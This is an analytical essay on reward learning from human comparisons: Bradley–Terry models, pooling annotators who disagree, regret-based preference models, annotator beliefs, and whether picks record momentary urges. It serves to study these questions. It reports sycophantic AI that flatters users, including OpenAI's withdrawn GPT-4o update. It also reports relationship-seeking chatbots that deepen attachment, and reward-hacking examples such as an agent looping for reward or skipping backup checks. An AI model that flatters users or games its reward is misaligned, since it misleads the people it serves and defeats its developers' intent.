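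A reward model that cannot distinguish two of the responses will miss the cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable loss into the part caused by treating different responses as alike and the part caused by win rates that no scores can fit. A more detailed representation of the responses reduces the first part but can increase the second, because it exposes more cycles. In the paper's experiments, which included three real preference datasets, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

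### One label per pair

A 70% cycle can only show up if someone labels the same pairs many times. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that usually only one annotator labels each comparison, since a second would double the cost. The recorded win rate is then either 0% or 100%, so an annotator who would pick A nine times in ten can leave the same record as one who chooses at random.

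Xiao and colleagues prove that even when each pair of responses to a prompt has only one label, the fitted scores rank a response first if it won all its comparisons. But this guarantee is about the recorded picks. Suppose 75% of people would pick A over each of three rivals, and a different person labels each of A's comparisons. A wins all three only about 42% of the time, so the response that most people favor will often lose at least one comparison, and the guarantee won't apply to it.

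Reward models learn from similar pairs because the data lacks repeats, so the 75% that such a model predicts is a rate across many people and many responses. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) notes that data from many people who each answer once has the same form as data from one person who answers many times. To treat repeated answers as one person's stable disposition, researchers have to assume that she answers afresh each time and that her way of choosing doesn't change. Experimenters put other questions between the repeats so that she won't just give her last answer from memory. Even then, a person who splits her picks evenly might have a fixed preference and make many mistakes, or her preference might vary.

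Economists who study demand usually interpret a choice probability as the share of a population that chooses an option, while psychologists usually interpret it as the variability of one person's choices. The Bradley–Terry formula is the same under both interpretations, and a typical comparison dataset has no repeated judgments that could help distinguish them.

### Pooling people who disagree

Suppose half the annotators always pick the shorter response and half always pick the longer one. The pooled rate of picking the shorter response is 50%, and a reward model that predicts this rate is perfectly calibrated. But no individual annotator has a 50% disposition, and anyone who knows which annotator is choosing can predict the next pick with certainty.

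*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) shows that what the scores record depends heavily on whether all the comparisons come from one person. If a single annotator follows Luce's rule and training has enough data, the exponential of the score is proportional to the weight she gives each response, so the scores do record her dispositions to choose. With two annotators, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes it hot, the same training yields a system that serves lukewarm coffee, which neither enjoys.

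They repeated the experiment with text, using two language models as artificial annotators. One was trained only on sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the other only on sentences of 30 to 50. A model trained on both annotators' picks combined produced medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator did. When the picks came from a single artificial annotator that favored both short and long sentences, the trained model produced both lengths, as it should have.

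In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the picks but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. For larger pools, they prove that the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that in this setting ranks each response by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes that annotators compare all pairs equally often, that each score can vary freely, and that training slightly penalizes large scores.

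The Borda count can overrule the majority on a pair. Imagine that three annotators rank the responses A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Win rates against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

Three of the five annotators would pick A over B, but the reward model scores B higher. If the developer removed C from the data, A would score higher. Under Luce's axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. Each of these annotators meets that requirement when choosing between A and B, but the scores fitted to their pooled picks do not.

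Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the customers who supply comparisons come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to leave the grants out. This saves the majority a little reading, but low-income students miss information they need to afford college. Under some conditions the learned ranking matches the average benefit to users, for example when the variation in value caused by hidden context has the same distribution for every response. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover that ranking from comparisons in every case, even with unlimited data.

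### Labeling a response and using it

Even one person's stable disposition may be a disposition to *label*. An annotator reads two explanations of a tenancy law and picks the more thorough one. If she had to find the relevant sentence while her landlord waited on the phone, she might choose the three-line answer every time. These two dispositions don't conflict, because they apply in different circumstances.

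The Borda count gives some annotators a reason to choose the response they like less. In the example above, the three who favor A could click C over B, although they like B better. B's average win rate would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would come first with 60%. They might do this reliably enough for a reward model to learn to predict it, but their choice of C over B would not show that they prefer C. Siththaranjan and colleagues raise this incentive as a theoretical vulnerability and do not report annotators acting on it. Most paid annotators probably know too little about other annotators' choices to try this, though an organized group of users might.

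Hausman's argument that choices reveal preferences only together with beliefs also applies to comparison data. An annotator may believe she is choosing a label, a reply for a stranger or a reply for herself. That belief affects which response she picks, but the data doesn't include it.

### Is it enough to predict the labels?

A developer could accept all of this and reply that she never needed to know anyone's dispositions. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) contrasts economists, who mainly want to understand the world and put much of their effort into finding out people's objectives, with reinforcement learning researchers, who mainly want to act well in the world. From the second point of view, a reward model is a tool for improving a chatbot, so a summary of labeling behavior is good enough if the chatbot improves.

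There are good reasons to accept this reply. The approach worked for InstructGPT, whose responses the contractors preferred. When one response answers the question and the other is garbled, almost everyone picks the first, whether they are labeling responses or using them, so it matters little whether the score describes one person or a crowd. Even if the formula is wrong in detail, training finds the version of it that best fits the win rates, and for many pairs that version will at least rank the two responses correctly.

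The reply is weaker where people differ, because an accurate summary of a group's preferences may be a poor guide to what any one member wants. In the pool split between short and long answers, 50% is the best prediction a reward model can make without information about who is asking, and more comparisons from the same pool would only confirm it. A developer who wants to give each user the length they prefer has to record who made each comparison or ask the user.

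It can also fail when the pool mixes picks made for different purposes. In HH-RLHF, half the comparisons are about which response is more helpful and half are about which is less harmful, but the standard reward model's input doesn't include which criterion the annotator was using. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness picks scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 4% of these prompts. A model trained on both kinds of pick did so for 25%, although its accuracy at predicting helpfulness picks was only about four percentage points lower than that of a model trained on those alone.

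Their remedy, distributional preference learning, has the reward model output a range of possible scores for each response. The range is wide where the hidden context matters. When they judged each response by the low end of its range, one version of the method favored the harmful answer for only 13% of the prompts, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The method used the same comparisons, so the data still contain part of what a single score leaves out.

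Changing the formula doesn't help when annotators judge answers under different circumstances from the people who use them. If annotators reward thoroughness because they have time to read, a reward model could predict all their labels and still train a chatbot to write answers that are too long for someone in a hurry. High accuracy on new labels would not reveal the mistake, because the annotators who supplied them also had time to read. To find it, the developer would have to observe what people choose when they need the answer themselves.

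## What do annotators compare: outcomes, decisions or prospects?

Annotators who compare two finished answers can read each one to the end, but those who help train a robot or a game-playing program often see two short clips that stop before the task is over. In an example from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't yet hit. In the other, a car avoids a crash and only scrapes the wall. Only the second car is damaged, but Knox and colleagues expect most people to pick its clip.

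An annotator who prefers one driving clip to another may be judging what happened during the clip, how well the car drove, or how much its situation improved. A developer who assumes the wrong basis for these choices may train a reward model that fits them well and still misunderstand its scores.

### Three formulas for the same pick

Researchers call the behavior in each clip a segment, and the robot or program that acts in it the agent. They assume that each step earns a reward, which reflects what the annotator wants and which the developer is trying to recover. Let V be the agent's prospects in a given situation, meaning the total reward it can expect from then on if it always acts as well as possible. Let Q be the same total if it first takes one particular action and acts as well as possible after that. Then

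partial return = sum of the rewards in the segment

regret = sum over the steps of (V before the step − Q of the action taken)

change in expected return = partial return + V at the end − V at the start

Any of these can replace the score in the Bradley–Terry formula, but regret must be negated because less regret is better. Most developers have assumed partial return, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized in 2017.

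Suppose a delivery van is on a straight road, with its goal four cells to the right and a coin in each of the two cells to its left. Each move subtracts 1 from the van's reward, each coin adds 1 the first time the van reaches it, and the goal adds 50 and ends the task. Driving straight to the goal gives 50 − 4 = 46. Fetching the coins first would add 2 but take four extra moves, for a total of 44, so the van's prospects at the start are 46.

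In segment A the van moves two cells left and collects both coins. In segment B it moves two cells right.

| | Segment A (coins) | Segment B (towards the goal) |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | −2 |
| Prospects at the start | 46 | 46 |
| Prospects at the end | 44 | 48 |
| Change in expected return | 0 + 44 − 46 = −2 | −2 + 48 − 46 = 0 |
| Regret | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Each move in segment A has a regret of 1, because the coin offsets the move but the van will have to drive back. Annotators should pick A 88% of the time if they go by partial return, which puts A ahead by 2, but only 12% of the time if they go by regret, which puts B ahead by 2.

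In this example, the change in expected return is regret with its sign reversed, as it always is when nothing depends on chance. The two differ when chance plays a part. Suppose an agent can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble that is equally likely to win 9 or lose 10. The gamble loses 0.5 on average, so it has a regret of 0.5 even if the agent wins. The change in expected return is 9 after a win and −10 after a loss. An annotator who judges the decision would prefer the safe segment to the winning gamble, while one who judges how much the agent's position improved would prefer the win. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), which tests ways of steering annotators towards one model or another, therefore treats the two as separate models.

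Now suppose the prize is 11 instead of 9, so that the gamble is worth taking. An annotator who always picks the higher partial return would still rank the win first, the safe choice second and the loss last. A developer can't tell from these picks whether the agent should gamble, no matter how many she collects. If the annotator sometimes picks the lower return, the rate at which she does so can help, because it also reflects how large the differences in return are. Knox and colleagues prove that picks based on regret always identify the best behavior, given unlimited comparisons of every pair of segments. The proof assumes that annotators can tell good decisions from bad ones, which is harder in tasks they know little about.

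### What people did in the delivery game

To find out which model fits people's real choices, Knox and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and taught them a larger version of the van game. Its 10-by-10 grid had two kinds of road, coins, roadblocks, and sheep, with a penalty of 50 for hitting one. Participants learned the rewards as dollar amounts and practiced driving the van. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, choosing one segment or answering "same" or "can't tell". After removing the "can't tell" answers and the participants who seemed not to understand the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

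The researchers had set the rewards themselves, so they could calculate the partial return and regret of every segment. A model that always predicts an even split has an average loss of 0.69. Partial return reduced the loss to 0.62, and regret reduced it to 0.57. Very roughly, these losses correspond to assigning probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% to the answers people chose. Regret fitted better than partial return, but it left most of the variation unexplained. The researchers had deliberately made bad driving easy to spot and the best route hard to work out, so some departures from the regret model were to be expected.

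Another test compared pairs of segments with the same difference in partial return. Participants still tended to pick the segment in which the van's prospects had improved more, so they were considering more than the rewards within each segment.

The researchers then fitted reward functions to the answers, without using the true rewards, and calculated the best driving under each fitted function. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to nearly optimal driving. With between 18 and about 90, the regret model did so more often than partial return. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to improve partial return's results. Without that batch, partial return led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

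The study is good evidence that people consider more than partial return when they know what the agent is supposed to achieve. It can't show whether they were judging decisions or prospects, because nothing in the game depended on chance.

### When a score already includes the future

The *optimal advantage* of an action is its regret with the sign reversed. It is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. In the van example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, while a step away from it, with no coin to collect, has an advantage of −2, because the van takes that step and then a step back, each with a reward of −1.

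Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, warn that developers can confuse advantage with reward. If annotators choose by regret but the developer fits a model that assumes they choose by partial return, the model's scores approximate advantages. The developer then trains an agent to maximize the sum of these scores as if they were rewards, although each score already accounts for future rewards.

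If the scores were exact, this would do no harm. The highest possible total would be 0, and the agent could reach it only by taking the best action at every step. Training could even be faster, since each score would show immediately whether a step was right. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be why methods based on partial return work so well even though partial return describes people's choices poorly.

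But comparisons don't fix the zero point of these scores either. Suppose the fitted scores are all 1.5 too high. The predicted choices between segments of equal length stay the same, but a step towards the goal now scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. The van can go back and forth and gain 1 on every round trip, so it collects the most reward by never delivering anything. Scores that are too low can instead lead an agent to end a task it should continue.

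Agents trained to accumulate the fitted scores performed differently from agents that simply took the highest-scoring action at each step in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those 75, the direction of the difference matched this explanation. Taking the highest-scoring action avoids the problem because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which is highest. Another partial remedy is to include in the comparisons steps after the task has ended, with their reward fixed at zero.

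### What the annotator expects to happen next

Regret and change in expected return both depend on what could happen after the segment, and an annotator may be wrong about that. Hausman's point that choice depends on belief therefore applies to every segment. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine an annotator who wants an agent on a grid to reach a treasure on its right as quickly as possible. She picks a segment in which it moves left, because she wrongly believes that an agent leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right. A developer who assumes that she understands the grid would conclude that she wants something on the left.

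Marklund and Van Roy's alternative is the *bootstrapped return*, which is the partial return plus the annotator's estimate of the agent's prospects at the end of the segment. The developer fits the rewards and these estimates separately, then trains the agent on the rewards alone. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this can recover what the annotator wants even when her estimates are wrong, provided that her choices follow the formula and she expects each segment to affect the future only temporarily.

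In a simulation, two artificial annotators had the same goal, but only one believed that the agent could pass through the walls. The method recovered the same rewards from both. On a grid of only 25 cells, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward range. Learning was faster when both segments in a comparison ended in the same place, because the annotator's estimates then canceled out.

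Annotators can also be wrong about what the agent is able to do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one far from the edge. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but a car that sometimes swerves should take the longer one. An annotator who overestimates how well the car drives may teach it to take the cliff road.

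Their belief-based model keeps the form of the regret model but replaces perfect future behavior with the behavior the annotator expects:

P(A over B) = σ(α × (sum of expected advantages in A − sum of expected advantages in B))

The expected advantage of an action is how much better or worse it is than what the annotator imagines the agent usually does. The number α sets how consistently she picks the segment with the higher sum. The full formula also gives later steps less weight.

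An ideal belief, in this theory, is one that leads to the picks from which the agent would learn to perform best. Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the harm from departing from it. If an annotator misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent's expected total reward falls short of the best achievable by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. With an error of 2 and a γ of 0.9, the loss is at most 20. The proof covers comparisons of single steps, made without random mistakes, and assumes that the trained agent follows every pick exactly.

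They also ran a simulation that varied how often the agent acted at random and how often an artificial annotator assumed it did. When the agent never acted at random, the average return was 7.9 if the annotator assumed the correct rate and 3.5 if it assumed a rate of 50%. When the agent acted at random half the time, the correct assumption gave −7.4 and assuming no random actions gave −8.5. The correct assumption did best at three of the four rates tested. The exception was a rate of 10%, where assuming no random actions gave a return of 3.1, compared with 1.5 for the correct assumption.

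To test whether such beliefs affect people's choices, the researchers recruited 259 participants for a study of self-driving cars. One group first watched a video of a car driving well, another watched a car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, both cars drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. For example, one car overtook a slow driver while the other stayed behind.

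After attention checks and balancing, 46 participants remained in each group, and the analysis used only the answers they were extremely confident about. Those who had seen the crash favored cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the chance that the one who saw the crash is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. The group without a video didn't differ significantly from either of the others.

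Participants commented on which skills the car needed, and GPT-4 rated those comments for safety. The comments suggest that the videos changed what participants thought of the car. But a crash video may also make people more cautious about driving in general, which the comments can't rule out. The study shows that what annotators have just seen can change their picks, but it is weaker evidence that beliefs about the agent's ability explain the whole change.

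### Single answers and longer tasks

For single answers, the three models make the same prediction if the task ends with the response. Both responses follow the same prompt, so the prospects at the start are equal and cancel out, and there are no prospects left at the end. Only the score difference in the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula remains.

In a conversation, counting prospects as well as partial return can change which reply ranks higher. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to draft a lease without saying where the property is. One reply is a generic draft, worth 3 to the user now and only 2 more later, after corrections. The other asks for the location, which is worth nothing yet but leads to a draft worth 8. The generic draft has the higher partial return, but with prospects included it totals 5 against the question's 8. An annotator's choice therefore depends on whether she imagines the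 rest of the conversation.

Knox and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the developers of ChatGPT and similar chatbots trained them to make each reply score as highly as possible, without counting the scores of later replies. If the annotators' choices reflect partial return, this training ignores the rest of the conversation for no stated reason. If they reflect regret, the annotators have already taken later turns into account, so the same training code is correct.

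Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, build a training method on the second interpretation. They argue that people who read part of a solution imagine how it will continue and compare it with what the writer could have done instead. Their version of regret is the gap between the best achievable result and the result to expect if the model that wrote the text carries on in its own way. With π for the language model in training and π₀ for the original model, the score of a step is

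β × (log(π(step) / π₀(step)) − later divergence)

Direct preference optimization uses the first term. The second term lowers the score when the model that wrote the text later behaves differently from π.

On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares answers, a model with 4 billion parameters had a length-adjusted win rate of 55% after this training, against 33% with direct preference optimization. KTO, a method based on a psychological theory of gains and losses, reached 52% and beat the regret method on another test, Arena-Hard. These results show that the method can train better models, but they provide little evidence about how annotators judge, because the preference pairs were synthetic or came from sorting correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. Kim and colleagues rely on earlier work in psychology for their claim about people.

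*SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return and regret, in which annotators take some account of what follows a segment but need to know less about how the environment works than the regret model assumes.

Developers can also compare complete runs of an AI agent. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026), for example, applies the Bradley–Terry formula to whole sequences of actions. Annotators then don't have to guess how a run would continue, but a single label gives little information about which steps were good. A bad decision can also turn out well by luck. Suppose one agent deletes a folder without checking for a backup, another checks first, and a backup turns out to exist. Both get the same result, but the first finishes sooner. An annotator who judges only the outcome may pick the first run, and a reward model trained on many such picks would favor agents that don't check.

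## Do comparisons record momentary urges?

An annotator can understand both responses and still choose one that she wouldn't stand by a minute later. If the annotator in the business-plan example gives in to the praise, the dataset records her urge but not what she thinks of it. How much this matters for a reward model depends on how strong such urges are and whether people reject them afterward.

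### Being drawn to something and approving of it

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of this kind of conflict in 1971, summarized in course notes from Pomona College. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as a smoker's wish that she didn't crave cigarettes. When a person wants a particular desire to move her to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. He gives the example of a doctor who wants to feel a craving for a drug to understand his addicted patients. The doctor has a second-order desire but not a second-order volition, because he doesn't want to act on the craving.

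Frankfurt then compares three addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug and wants not to act on the craving, but takes the drug anyway. The "wanton" addict never considers which of his desires he should act on. The willing addict has the same craving and is delighted to have it. All three take the drug, so someone who recorded only whether each man took it could not tell them apart.

In a later lecture, Frankfurt (2005) traces such attitudes to our ability to observe our own minds, which lets us approve or disapprove of what we notice ourselves feeling. An annotator does this when she notices that the praise has pleased her and discounts it, but she may not have time to if she clicks after two seconds.

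Psychologists also distinguish between wanting something and liking it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence that the brain produces the two separately. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine (a chemical messenger) in the relevant brain regions never ate on their own. But when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths, the rats showed the usual signs of pleasure, such as licking their lips. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly, but they didn't seem to enjoy it more.

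In a study of cocaine users, one button delivered a very low dose of the drug and another delivered only salt water. The users said that both were worthless, yet they kept pressing the cocaine button more often. They were drawn to the drug without knowing it. But we shouldn't expect ordinary choices to look like this. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* proposes that the same reward explains both why we seek it and what we feel when we get it, so wanting and liking would normally go together.

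Frankfurt's distinction differs from Robinson and Berridge's. The annotator who clicks on the praise both wants it and likes it, but she doesn't approve of her choice. A student who opens a dull but useful textbook approves of the choice without enjoying the book. So we can't tell from evidence that people enjoy flattering answers whether they would approve of having picked them.

### Why more use can mean less benefit

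*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces a model of online feeds with the example of a party guest who eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl without noticing. The host must decide whether to refill it. In the model, a platform's only goal is to make its users better off, but it can observe only how much they view.

In the model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of the user. After each post or video, the impulsive self reacts first. If the item appeals to it, which happens with probability p, the user goes straight on to the next item. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay.

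While the reflective self is still interested, each item is worth v to it on average. W is what the user could have gained by spending the same time on something else, and q is the chance that the reflective self's interest survives each item. A session then has two parts:

1. The reflective self is interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each.
2. Its interest has ended, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Each costs W and gives nothing back.

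Adding the two parts gives

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A higher p makes the session longer and, if nothing else changes, the benefit smaller. A higher q raises both, provided that v is greater than W. For example, with v = 2 and W = 1:

| Content | p | q | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
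| Harder to stop | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| Much harder to stop | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 2/3 | 3 | 3 |
| Interesting for much longer | 0 | 3/4 | 4 | 4 |

A platform that counts only items can't distinguish the second row from the fourth, or the third from the fifth. If it keeps raising p, viewing increases until the benefit reaches zero. Beyond that point, the reflective self, which can foresee how sessions will go, won't open the app at all, and viewing suddenly drops from its peak of four items to none.

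Appealing to impulse isn't always harmful in this model. Suppose that content that is harder to stop viewing is also more valuable, with v = 2 + 2p, and q stays at 1/2. The benefit then rises from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1/2. After that it falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.84 and the user views more than seven items per session.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most-used content isn't the most beneficial, it is harder to stop using or it holds the reflective self's interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second explanation can apply without any impulse. For example, a viewer may sit through a long series of instructional videos because nobody has made the short one that would have been enough. If no content is very hard to stop and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing use comes close to maximizing benefit. A platform can survey users after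 their sessions to find out which situation it is in. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also hard to stop.

### A small pull in one direction

Choosing between two responses is different from deciding whether to keep scrolling, but an annotator could also make some of these choices on impulse and others on reflection. Suppose two responses are equally good, but one flatters the user. On reflection, the annotator would pick each half the time. If she chooses on impulse in one comparison out of ten, and always picks the flattering response when she does, she will pick it 55% of the time overall. The Bradley–Terry model then scores that response 0.2 higher than the other.

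Later training can magnify this small difference. With β at 0.1, the exact solution described earlier makes the flattering response about seven times as likely as the critical one if the two started out equally likely. More data won't help, because the slips all favor the flattering response and so don't cancel out. The same impulse does less damage when one response is clearly better. If she would always choose the critical response on reflection, she still chooses it 90% of the time.

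### How much do people favor flattery?

Researchers call it sycophancy when an AI system agrees with its users or flatters them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants, on how people react to it. In two of them, participants imagined being a person whom users of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read a reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

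Participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live study, the gap was about half a point on a seven-point scale, and people who had talked to the approving chatbot were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. In the imagined disputes, half of the participants who read an approving reply apologized or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person, compared with three quarters of those who read a disapproving one.

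In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. They had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. So the ratings may reflect users' dislike of being condemned as much as their enjoyment of flattery.

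Two studies from late 2026 suggest that dislike of objective responses accounts for a large part of the preference for sycophantic ones. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, each participant used one of four versions of an AI system: objective, default, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful than the other three, averaging 3.66 against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. But the default didn't differ significantly from either sycophantic version in respect, satisfaction or trust. Flattery didn't prolong the conversations either, which averaged between 3.3 and 3.6 exchanges in every group.

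*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested a range of replies to personal and work conflicts, from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings rose from critical replies to neutral or affirming ones, then fell once the replies became sycophantic. Participants found the critical replies the least warm, but in most conditions they didn't find the most flattering ones the warmest.

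On this evidence, a reward model trained on users' ratings would probably learn to penalize criticism before it learned to reward effusive praise. Penalizing criticism would still be a problem for a user whose business plan has a costly flaw.

People may also rate approving replies highly because they sincerely judge them to be good. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the approving AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". People who say this aren't giving in to praise against their better judgment, but the praise may have misled them. If so, they are choosing on the basis of a false belief, as Romeo does. Time to reflect may help someone resist an urge, but it won't correct a false belief if they have only the flattering reply to reflect on.

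### When the appeal wears off

If first impressions overstate what people will think later, ratings should change as people keep using the same system. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five versions. The warmest joked, claimed experiences of its own and tried to build a relationship, while the coldest was formal and distant.

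After the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. About half of this change came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking versions and half from people growing fonder of the distant ones. Moderately warm versions were the most popular throughout, and very warm ones put people off.

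Attachment, by contrast, increased. People who used the warm versions felt sadder when their conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this sadness grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Meanwhile, their sense that the AI understood them declined, and the month of conversations had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as people coming to want the AI more without liking it more.

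They also conclude that the short-term preferences developers usually train on overestimate how much people will approve of such behavior in the long run. Their data support this well for engagement. But people can tire of a song without regretting that they enjoyed it, so fading appeal doesn't show that they would disown their first reaction. Participants' ratings of how *helpful* the AI was hardly differed between warm and cold versions throughout the month. So even on the first day, people could tell an engaging conversation from a useful one when the researchers asked about each separately.

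### A thumbs-up, a vote and a paid label

The urge reading best fits a user's quick reaction. Someone who clicks thumbs-up in the middle of a conversation sees only one answer, has no instructions, and is often the person the answer flatters. OpenAI added this kind of feedback to GPT-4o's training before the sycophantic update of April 2025. The company trains with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. It believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

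The episode is good evidence that training on what pleases users now can produce a model that serves them badly, but weaker evidence that users' clicks record momentary urges. OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so many of these clicks must be sensible judgments about errors. It also thought the chatbot's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. Nobody asked the users who had clicked thumbs-up whether they would take it back.

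A side-by-side vote lets the user compare answers. If one praises the user's plan and the other finds a flaw in it, the user can see what the praise left out. But the plan is still the user's own, and nobody has asked them to put usefulness before pleasure. OpenAI included such votes, along with thumbs and patterns of use, when it tested the update on a small group of users, but did not publish the votes separately. The experiments by Cheng's and Kirk's teams can't replace that missing data, because each participant dealt with only one AI and rated it without seeing the alternative. A momentary urge could well affect side-by-side votes, but how often it decides them is unknown.

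The idea that comparisons record momentary urges is hardest to apply to paid annotators, who usually work from written criteria and often judge answers that flatter somebody else. The closest evidence comes from the imagined disputes, in which Cheng and colleagues asked people to judge replies about a stranger's conflict. The preference for approval was at least as large there as in the live chats, at 0.6 to 0.9 points compared with about 0.5. So people don't need a real stake in a dispute to favor the reply that takes their side. However, Cheng and colleagues told participants to put themselves in the stranger's place, whereas an annotator may be told to check whether the reply is accurate.

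Paid annotators' choices could still reflect other momentary urges. A joke or an attractive layout may sway a tired annotator who would be unmoved by flattery. If she is clicking only to finish, the problem is different, because she may have no attitude toward either response.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI committed to treating personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process, which previously had none. These measures can catch a flattering model before release, but they don't show which of the clicks used to train it recorded momentary urges.

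### When enjoyment is a good reason

Someone who asks for a limerick usually wants to laugh, so picking the one that made her laugh isn't giving in to a momentary urge. People also have good reason to want a pleasant tone when they are practicing a language or asking for comfort after a funeral. On Hausman's account, a person's total ranking includes enjoyment along with everything else she finds relevant.

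People value some parts of sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) developed a questionnaire that separates sycophancy into several components. One of them, excitement, was associated with positive views of the AI, while obsequiousness was not. Sycophancy was also linked to empathy, so a developer who tried to remove everything that makes an answer pleasing might remove some of the warmth that users want for good reason.

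A person can also have an urge that doesn't cause their choice. The philosopher Greenspan discusses a case of Frankfurt's in which a man takes a drug only because he wants its effects. He doesn't know that he is addicted and would have taken it anyway, but the addiction plays no part in what he does. Similarly, an annotator may have a weakness for praise and still pick the response that praises a plan because the plan is sound.

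Gary Watson's 1975 challenge to Frankfurt, quoted in Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, raises a deeper objection to treating reflective attitudes as the person's real ones. Watson asked what gives a higher-order volition any special relation to oneself. If a person can be at odds with her desires, she can presumably be at odds with her desires about them. Frankfurt had answered that a person can commit herself decisively to one desire, but he later admitted this idea was "terribly obscure". A woman who grew up among people who looked down on romance novels may wish she didn't enjoy them, and that wish could be less her own than the enjoyment.

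Kleinberg and colleagues avoid the problem by stipulating that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. This is reasonable in a theoretical model, but a developer who does the same with real annotators has taken the position that reflective preferences should have priority.

Calling a pick an urge therefore requires evidence about the person who made it. A day later, a developer could show annotators some of their picks, point out the flattery, and ask whether they would choose differently. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people's preferences may shift once they can see the sycophancy. A changed answer wouldn't be enough, since the annotator might have been torn all along or might be embarrassed to admit what she enjoys. She would also have to regard the first pick as a mistake. Many annotators may have no view about their earlier picks, like Frankfurt's wanton, and then there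 would be no evidence that they endorsed or disowned the pull of the flattery.

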